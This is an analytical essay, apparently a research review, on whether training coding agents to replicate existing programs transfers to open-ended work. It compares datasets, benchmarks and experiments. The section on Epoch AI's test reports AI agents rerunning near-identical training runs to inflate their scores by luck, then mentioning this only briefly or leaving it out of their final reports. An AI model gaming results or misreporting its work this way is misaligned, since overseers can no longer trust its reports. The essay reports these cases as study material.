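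Some of these leads amount to only a few tasks. The lead is about four tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and less than two tasks on SWR100. It is also less than two tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks as implied by its scores. The standard deviations cover differences between runs but not the choice of benchmark tasks, so a different set of tasks could have given a noticeably larger or smaller lead.

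### Different teachers

The first comparison matches the amount of training but uses different teacher models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce Nemotron-Terminal and reports that this teacher scored 38.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses MiniMax M2 and M2.1, which scored about 30% in Pi and colleagues' table. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.6-27B for TMax, and that teacher scored 42.7%.

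The student scored 47.94% before any training. The set-ups differed, but these collections apparently had it imitate weaker models, which would explain why it gained so little. Ivison and colleagues had already found that imitating the TMax trajectories lowered the newer Qwen3.5-9B's score on an easier terminal benchmark from 41.9% to 35.5%, although it helped the older Qwen3-8B.

The teachers' own scores cannot be used to correct for the difference either. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five teachers on the same mix of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model but the worst teacher. Its student scored 3.75% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.61% for GLM-4.7's student.

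The collections also differ in how their makers selected trajectories. About half of TMax's 16,500 trajectories ended in failure, and LiteCoder-Terminal's makers had a language model judge the agent's behaviour instead of requiring the agent to pass tests. The SWR student imitated only attempts that had passed hidden tests. So the first comparison shows that SWR was the best of five available collections for this student, but not that replication tasks were the reason.

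### The same teacher for both kinds of task

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ran a second comparison with Qwen3.8-Max as the only teacher. The model made new attempts at ordinary tasks from TMax, with the same scaffold and limits (100 turns and one hour) as for SWR. The researchers trained one set of students on these attempts, one on successful SWR attempts and one on failed SWR attempts, again with 88.48 million tokens each. They report results for two of the four benchmarks.

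| Training data | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Successful SWR's lead | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Successful SWR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.94 ± 1.30 | 5.62 | 0.51 ± 0.87 | 3.03 |
| Ordinary TMax tasks | 49.06 ± 1.72 | 4.50 | 2.02 ± 1.75 | 1.52 |
| Failed SWR attempts | 46.82 ± 0.65 | 6.74 | 1.01 ± 0.87 | 2.53 |
| Successful SWR attempts | 53.56 ± 0.65 | – | 3.54 ± 0.87 | – |

With the same teacher, replication data still led ordinary task data by 4.50 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and all three replication runs beat all three ordinary-task runs. This is better evidence for replication than any gain MindForge or RecreationWorld reported, because neither the teacher nor the amount of training can explain it. The lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is only one task, and two of the three ordinary-task runs equalled the lower SWR runs.

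The SWR attempts had passed hidden tests, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they also selected the TMax attempts for success. If they didn't, part of the 4.50 points may come from the selection rather than from the kind of task.

Selecting the TMax attempts might not have been enough. The researchers call the task set TMax-15K, which probably means the original 14,601 tasks. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review those tasks, and it classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. They later repaired most of them. Tests that come from running existing software may therefore be an advantage of replication. Comparing replication data with the repaired tasks would show whether any advantage remains once ordinary tasks have good tests too.

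A single collection also can't represent all ordinary tasks. When Raoof and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed only the source of the tasks, their students' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.37% to 10.86%. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) likewise found that, with the same teacher, training on one collection of terminal tasks gave better results than training on any of three equally large samples of Nemotron-Terminal.

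TMax is at least a strong dataset to compare against. Ivison and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same model on TMax and on each of 12 other task collections. Only two of the 12 led to higher scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than the unrepaired version of TMax, and none led to higher scores than the repaired version. TMax also involves some replication, since one of its five kinds of test requires a program to match a reference on random inputs.

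### Successful and failed attempts

A student trained on failed SWR attempts scored 1.12 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than it had before training, and 6.74 points lower than a student trained on successful attempts. Both students had the same teacher, scaffold and kind of task. This counts against two explanations that MindForge did not rule out, general imitation of a stronger model and familiarity with the scaffold, because training on failed attempts also involved both.

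The result also supports using the reference software to select training data, as ProgramGym did and MindForge did not. In SWR, 1,591 of 2,781 teacher attempts failed in a basic way, producing programs that gave the same output for different hidden inputs. A student trained on such attempts may learn to stop once its program runs.

But the two sets differ in more than correctness. Failed attempts were longer, with a median of 85 turns against 58 for successes, and came disproportionately from hard tasks. Pairing a success and a failure on the same task would separate these effects. The experiment also doesn't include an unselected mixture of successes and failures, which MindForge used.

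Pi and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic terminal tasks. The model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on every attempt and 5.06% when trained only on successful ones. However, the full set had 264,207 examples and the successful set had 83,448, so the loss of data may have outweighed the benefit of cleaner examples. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the number of tokens, which required repeating successful attempts.

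### Repetition and faulty tasks

Repetition mattered a great deal. One pass through the 1,422 trajectories used 41.92 million tokens and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 only to 48.69%. The full 5.62-point gain appeared when the student was trained on each trajectory about twice on average. The score also rose with the number of different trajectories. With the budget fixed at 88.48 million tokens, it was 48.31% with 250 trajectories, 49.06% with 500, 50.56% with 838 and 53.56% with all 1,422.

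Another run shows roughly how much the scores vary for no obvious reason. Training on 1,500 entries sampled with repetition used about as much text as the single pass but scored 50.56%, 1.87 points higher. The 4.50-point lead over ordinary tasks is more than twice that difference, so it probably isn't due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's description of the training adds to the uncertainty, since five steps with batches of 128 would cover 640 entries, not 3,000.

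When Li and colleagues built the tasks without checking the reference outputs, 8.0% of the tasks were invalid and the student's score fell to 48.31%, which removed nearly the whole gain. They still used the complete grader to select trajectories. The invalid tasks seem too few to have caused this drop alone, and Li and colleagues note that the amount of training also differed.

### Limits of the comparison

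All these student models learned by imitation. Li and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, and ordinary tasks may do much better with it. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on TMax with reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems where it could use the terminal. Those gains are at least as broad as any from replication, though the model was smaller and had more room to improve.

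Reinforcement learning on SWR would also run into groups in which every attempt fails. If the teacher had a 22.8% chance of solving each task, it would have solved 54% of them within three attempts. It solved 27.9%, so its successes were concentrated in the easier tasks, and a weaker student would probably get no signal from most of the others under exact match. Partial credit might help, but failed programs already matched 75.4% of the expected output on average.

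The teacher and both students are Qwen models. The second student, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 41.57% to 47.57% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the researchers didn't train it on any other collection for comparison. The teacher had an hour for each task, which is short by the standards of Mechanize's proposal, so the experiment can't show whether copying large programs teaches an agent to manage a long project.

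A little evidence suggests that the training transfers to unfamiliar software. SWR100 includes 46 tasks from 20 software families that supplied no training data because the teacher never succeeded in them. The student's score on these tasks rose from 1.45% to 4.35%, or from less than one task to two.

Like the benchmarks in the MindForge experiment, all four state a goal and check the result automatically, so they don't measure open-ended work.

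## Tasks with no program to copy

The experiments on MindForge, RecreationWorld and scientific workflows tested models on tasks with a stated goal and usually an automatic check. Much software work has no stated goal or automatic check. A customer may have only a vague idea of what they want, and a working program may later have to meet requests that nobody has thought of. The main doubt about replication training is that it may do little to prepare an agent for such work.

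### What copying leaves out

In a replication task, the goal is to match an existing program, the agent can run that program to answer almost any question about correct behaviour, and the reward depends only on whether the outputs match. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever distinguishes high-scoring attempts from low-scoring ones, so it can't directly strengthen skills that don't affect the score. These seem to include choosing what to build, judging quality without an answer key and keeping code easy to change.

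A tangled copy of wc that passes every test earns the same reward as a tidy one. The agent also never has to decide whether to count a last line that doesn't end in a newline, because it copies what wc does. Someone writing a line counter for a text editor would have to decide, and might well choose the opposite.

Replication tasks also have very little noise. ProgramBench and ProgramGym discard tests that give different results when repeated, so an agent can usually trust a single comparison. Copying a program therefore gives an agent little practice at judging whether an improvement is real, a skill needed in research and performance work, where results often vary from run to run.

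There is no obvious reason for replication training to make a model better at open-ended work, and Mechanize itself doubted that the method would produce the open-ended abilities of people. The training could also make a model worse at such work, though this is speculative. A model that could always run the original during training may not learn any other way to check its work, and a model rewarded for reproducing bugs may become less likely to question a bad specification.

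The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate a teacher can pick up any of the teacher's habits, including how it organises code, even if those habits don't affect the score. MindForge, ProgramGym, RecreationWorld and the scientific workflow project all trained by imitation, so their results can't show whether rewarding a model for matching output would lead it to neglect everything else.

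### The case for general skills

The usual reply is that most of the skills needed to copy a program also apply to other work. To learn how an unknown program behaves, an agent has to make a guess, choose an input that could prove the guess wrong, and revise it. Developers do much the same when debugging unfamiliar code. Copying a large program also takes planning, keeping track of unfinished parts and recovering from errors. Open-ended projects need all of these, and a model may already have learned some of the judgement they require from the many discussions of software design in its pre-training data.

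Replication may reward good structure indirectly. An agent that spends hundreds of steps on its own code will probably find a tangled program harder to correct, so tidier attempts may pass more tests. This effect should grow with the size of the program, but it ends once the agent submits its work. It doesn't seem strong on ProgramBench, where copies with few, long functions still passed at least 75% of the tests.

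The best evidence for the reply comes from the scientific workflow experiment, where training on replication data beat training on ordinary terminal tasks by 4.50 points, with the same teacher for both. Some of what the student learned evidently helped with tasks that don't involve copying. This supports transfer to other well-specified work but leaves the harder part of the question open.

The overall record of AI progress doesn't settle the question of transfer either. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use reinforcement learning. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Poor transfer would produce a gap like this, but measures of checkable work can't show whether the gap exists.

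### Expert-written tasks without a reference

The main alternative to replication is to pay experts to write tasks. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI reported training Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes an existing project in response to a detailed request. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, and other tests check that the rest of the project still works. In the other 700, the agent produces a specified result from the command line, and hidden checks inspect the final state of the computer. The agent never has a correct solution or a reference program to compare its work with.

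The reward for changing a project is

R = (F_1 + F_2 + … + F_N) / N if every test of existing behaviour passes, and R = 0 otherwise,

where N is the number of checks on the new behaviour and F_j is the result of check j, from 0 to 1. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25. An attempt that satisfies all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0. If the reward were a plain pass rate over all 112 tests, these attempts would score 0.92 and 0.99, and the model would have little reason either to finish the feature or to protect the rest of the project. The command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is simply the share of checks satisfied.

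The model trained without a teacher. It made eight attempts at each task and went through the set about once, making roughly 13,800 attempts in total. The table shows the share of tasks it solved before and after training, with a 95% confidence interval for each gain.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
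| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, but the improvement was significant at p < 0.001 when Mehta and colleagues pooled the scores. They counted Terminal-Bench 3 and Terminal-Bench 4 as one benchmark because the second is a revision of the first. However, they trained only one model, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

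SWE-Marathon is the most interesting of the six because 13 of its 20 projects are clones or reproductions of existing software. The trained model solved five projects instead of one, although its training tasks were much smaller and had no reference program. The increase could be luck (p = 0.089), and the paper doesn't report results for the clones separately. If the increase is real, models may not need training on copying software to do it well.

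Surge's gains were also close to MindForge's on the two benchmarks both projects used. MindForge gained 5.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.2 on DeepSWE. On SWE-Bench Pro, rebuilding whole Python projects from specifications added 5.2 points in the RepoFactory experiment, and Surge's earlier training on office work added 5.8. So four different kinds of practice each added about five points on that benchmark. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the models, starting scores and training methods differed, and six other collections of coding tasks added nothing in the RepoFactory experiment. Still, these gains are not evidence that copying prepares models to fix other people's code better than the alternatives do.

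Replication has a clearer advantage in cost. Surge doesn't say what its tasks cost to write, but 1,700 of them would cost about $4 million at $2,400 each, which is in the range Mechanize expected laboratories to pay for good tasks. ProgramGym's 1,648 environments probably took about $5,000 worth of tokens. A replication task could therefore be worth building even if it taught a model much less than an expert's task, at least until the computing to train on it costs more than the task itself.

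Surge sells training data, and the 1,700 tasks came from its own collections, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

### Building one's own evidence

Mehta and colleagues think that the model mostly learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming. The untrained model had often come close to finishing tasks. It failed 83 in their own run of DeepSWE, but its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests of the new behaviour.

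They then compared the two versions' attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. One task listed 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. The untrained model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed all 137. In another task, default values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model supported them only in anonymous functions, and all the tests it wrote used that form, so it never found the mistake. The trained model started with the named-function example in the specification and then tried several other forms.

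Mechanize hoped that replication would bring the same kind of improvement. Another change in the model's behaviour is harder to connect with replication. When a task supplied nothing to check against, the trained model built something itself:

- For a program that solves equations in two dimensions, it chose a solution first, worked out which input would produce exactly that solution, and used the pair as a test. The untrained model had wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its program on data based on the same assumption.
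- For a simulated games console written in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, it wrote a second version of the machine in Python and compared the two after each instruction.
- For a program that decompresses Zstandard files, in an environment without the original tool, it wrote a compressor and checked that its decompressor could recover the original data.

Of these checks, the test with the chosen solution is the most independent, because its right answer is mathematically certain. The Python machine and the compressor came from the same model as the programs they checked, so a misunderstanding by the model could affect both. If the model misread the Zstandard format, for example, its compressor and decompressor could agree and still fail on real files. The model passed the hidden tests in this case, but agreement between its own programs is weaker evidence than agreement with the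 original tool would be.

An agent that copies software can run the original at any time, so it rarely needs to invent such checks. This is a plausible reason to expect less transfer from replication than from Surge's tasks. Developers could easily restrict access to the original by limiting the number of runs or removing it partway through, and still use it to grade the result afterwards. The agent would then have to decide what was worth testing on the original and find other ways to check the rest.

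Surge's explanation is less certain than its scores. The researchers chose examples in which the untrained model failed and the trained model succeeded, so the trained model was bound to look more careful. They didn't count how often each habit appeared across all the tasks. They connect each habit to a feature of the training, such as the absence of a reference solution, but they didn't check whether the habit disappears when a model is trained without that feature.

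Unlike MindForge's student, which made about twice as many tool calls after training, Surge's model took fewer steps. Its median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Its gains on those benchmarks therefore don't seem to come from working longer, although a single step can contain a lot of reasoning and the paper doesn't report token counts.

Surge's tasks are still far from open-ended. Each has a precise specification and a hidden grader, so an expert has already decided what to build and what counts as success. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work without a program to copy, but it doesn't show whether the model could also learn to do without a specification.

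### Extending one's own code

Code that is easy to change matters only if somebody changes it, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a program from a specification and then extend its own code as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the agent never sees the tests or upcoming requirements.

In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. In later stages it has to add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, searching by code structure, automatic corrections, and support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the last. A replication task would describe the finished tool from the start, so the agent would not have to do these rewrites.

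The benchmark measures the structure of the code as well as its behaviour. For each function f, it calculates

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is the cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4, the large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 16 each. The erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. A separate measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

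The May 2026 version reports results for 15 models, six of which are shown in the table. The first three columns of figures give the share of stages each model solved, depending on which tests its program had to pass.

| Model | All tests, including earlier stages | Tests of the new stage | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
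| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

No model got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the core tests at two thirds of the 196 stages but passed every test at only 29. This is partly because tests from earlier stages still count, so one fault in the first version can make all later versions fail. Much stronger models have come out since May, and ProgramBench scores rose very quickly over the same period, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

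The decline in code quality may matter more than the scores. Erosion rose in 77% of the attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 Python projects on public sites, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The comparison isn't quite fair, because programmers usually had much longer to tidy those projects than the two hours an agent got for each stage. When Orlanski and colleagues asked the agents for better code, the first versions were better, but quality then declined at about the same rate as before. Those prompts also raised the average cost by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

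It is less clear how much the messy code caused the later failures. The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, but later features may be more difficult. To separate the two causes, some agents would have to add the same feature to a clean version written by an expert, but SlopCodeBench always makes the agent continue with its own code.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* supports the same conclusion with evidence from existing projects. Its benchmark, SWE-STEP, chains together 963 past changes from six Python repositories. Testing changes one at a time overestimated agents' abilities by up to 20 percentage points, because it hid how earlier mistakes affected later work. Agents also left the code more complex than human developers did, even when it passed the tests.

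Adding a structure metric to the reward might not help much. In the example with an erosion of 0.5, splitting the large function into two, each with a complexity of 8 or 9, would reduce the erosion to zero even if it made the code harder to follow. A model trained on this score could learn to make such splits everywhere.

Replication offers a more natural solution. Most established programs have a series of past releases, and an agent could copy them in order, building on its own code each time. Its code would be checked against the matching release at each stage, and it wouldn't know what was coming next. This training would reward code that is easy to extend, without anyone having to define what makes it so. It still wouldn't teach an agent to choose what the next release should contain.

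### Research questions

Research is about as far from copying as computer work gets, because the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The findings weren't on the web, so the agents couldn't look them up. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing for experiments and full internet access.

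The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers wrote that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. They rated originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers took, but then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets.

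Some of the failures involved persistence and following instructions, and had little to do with scientific taste. Both agents used less than half of their credit and stopped with hours left, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also ignored explicit limits on paper length. Mechanize hoped that replication would teach models to persist and to follow long instructions, so training on copying might help with these failures.

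Replication training seems less likely to improve how the agents respond to criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. An agent copying a program can see the correct output when its version fails a comparison, whereas a critical review points out a problem without giving the right answer, and sometimes the only remedy is to start again.

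Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model or scaffold.

Agents have reportedly succeeded at related work with looser instructions. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a "fairly underspecified prompt". Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page system card, OpenAI's description of the model and its testing, doesn't mention this. Even if the report is accurate, a task with vague instructions isn't necessarily open-ended. Post-training has established methods, and developers can measure the resulting model on benchmarks, so an agent can fill in many missing details from common practice.

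### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave agents a fixed goal and let them choose the method. The agents had to invent a way of training language models that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

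Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it greatly slowed training. At equal training time, the part that counted achieved 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier methods that the model had access to. Prime Intellect, an AI company that runs similar experiments, likewise found that none of its agents produced a fundamentally new method. It also found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

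Noise also caused trouble in Epoch AI's test. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that one run would score well by luck. They recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 acknowledged there that its extra runs had no purpose except to find a version of the model with a higher score. Its final report referred to these runs only briefly, and Sol left them out of its own report altogether. The score alone would have made both methods look better than they were. This trick doesn't work on a replication task with stable tests, because running the same program again gives the same output. That makes replication safer to train on in this respect, but it also gives a model no chance to learn not to exploit luck.

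Results from later models gave some support to the reply about general skills. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training, so their task was closer to rebuilding a method than inventing one. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. Training on replication might help agents carry out ideas, although an agent rebuilding SDPO has only a description to work from and can't run the original to see where its version differs.

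### Work that is hard to score

Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tested models on tasks without an automatic check when they updated their measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

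Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But such ratings are coarse, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish. Transfer is hard to measure for the same reason, since researchers might not be able to tell if replication training made a model slightly better at designing evaluations.

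OpenAI has reported a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more checkable. People disagree about what the gap means. It may not come from a lack of judgement, because real tasks also differ from test tasks in other ways, such as how much background knowledge they assume.

The weaknesses that models showed in all these tests are the ones to expect if the doubt about replication is justified. But the tests don't show that training on replication fails to correct those weaknesses, because none of them compares a model trained on replication with a similar model trained on something else. For most of the models tested, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether their training included any replication tasks.

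### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A suitable experiment would start with several copies of one model and train them by reinforcement learning in three different ways:

- One group would copy programs that it could run, with hidden tests as the grader.
- Another would write the same programs, with the same tests, from a detailed specification and without the original.
- A third would work on expert-written tasks like Surge's.

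Every group would use the same scaffold and the same amount of computing, and the researchers would train several models in each group to see how much the results vary by chance. Comparing the two groups that work on the same programs would show how much running the original helps or hurts. Comparing those two groups with the third would show whether copying programs is better or worse practice than tasks written by experts.

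The researchers would then test every model, including the untrained one, in a scaffold that none had used in training. Each would have the same fixed token budget, so that working longer couldn't explain a gain. The tests would include ordinary coding benchmarks, SlopCodeBench, deliberately vague requests from simulated customers, and research questions. People who didn't know which model had done the work would grade the last two. The models that practised copying should improve on all the tests if the skills are general, but if the doubt is right, they should improve on the ordinary benchmarks and stay about the same on the rest.

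The research questions would be the expensive part. Suppose that two models answer the same questions, that their scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The number of questions needed is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 32.

At the $3,000 per attempt that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, comparing just two models would cost up to $192,000, and experts would have to review 64 papers. The models would also have to be strong enough to produce papers of varying quality, because the comparison can't reveal a difference between the kinds of training if nearly every paper receives the lowest marks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1 and 2 out of 6.

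A much cheaper first step would be to run SlopCodeBench on a model before and after replication training. A full run with GPT-5.5 cost $296. The comparison would show whether the model's code is easier or harder to extend after it has practised copying finished programs, but not whether the change came from the copying or from imitating a stronger teacher.
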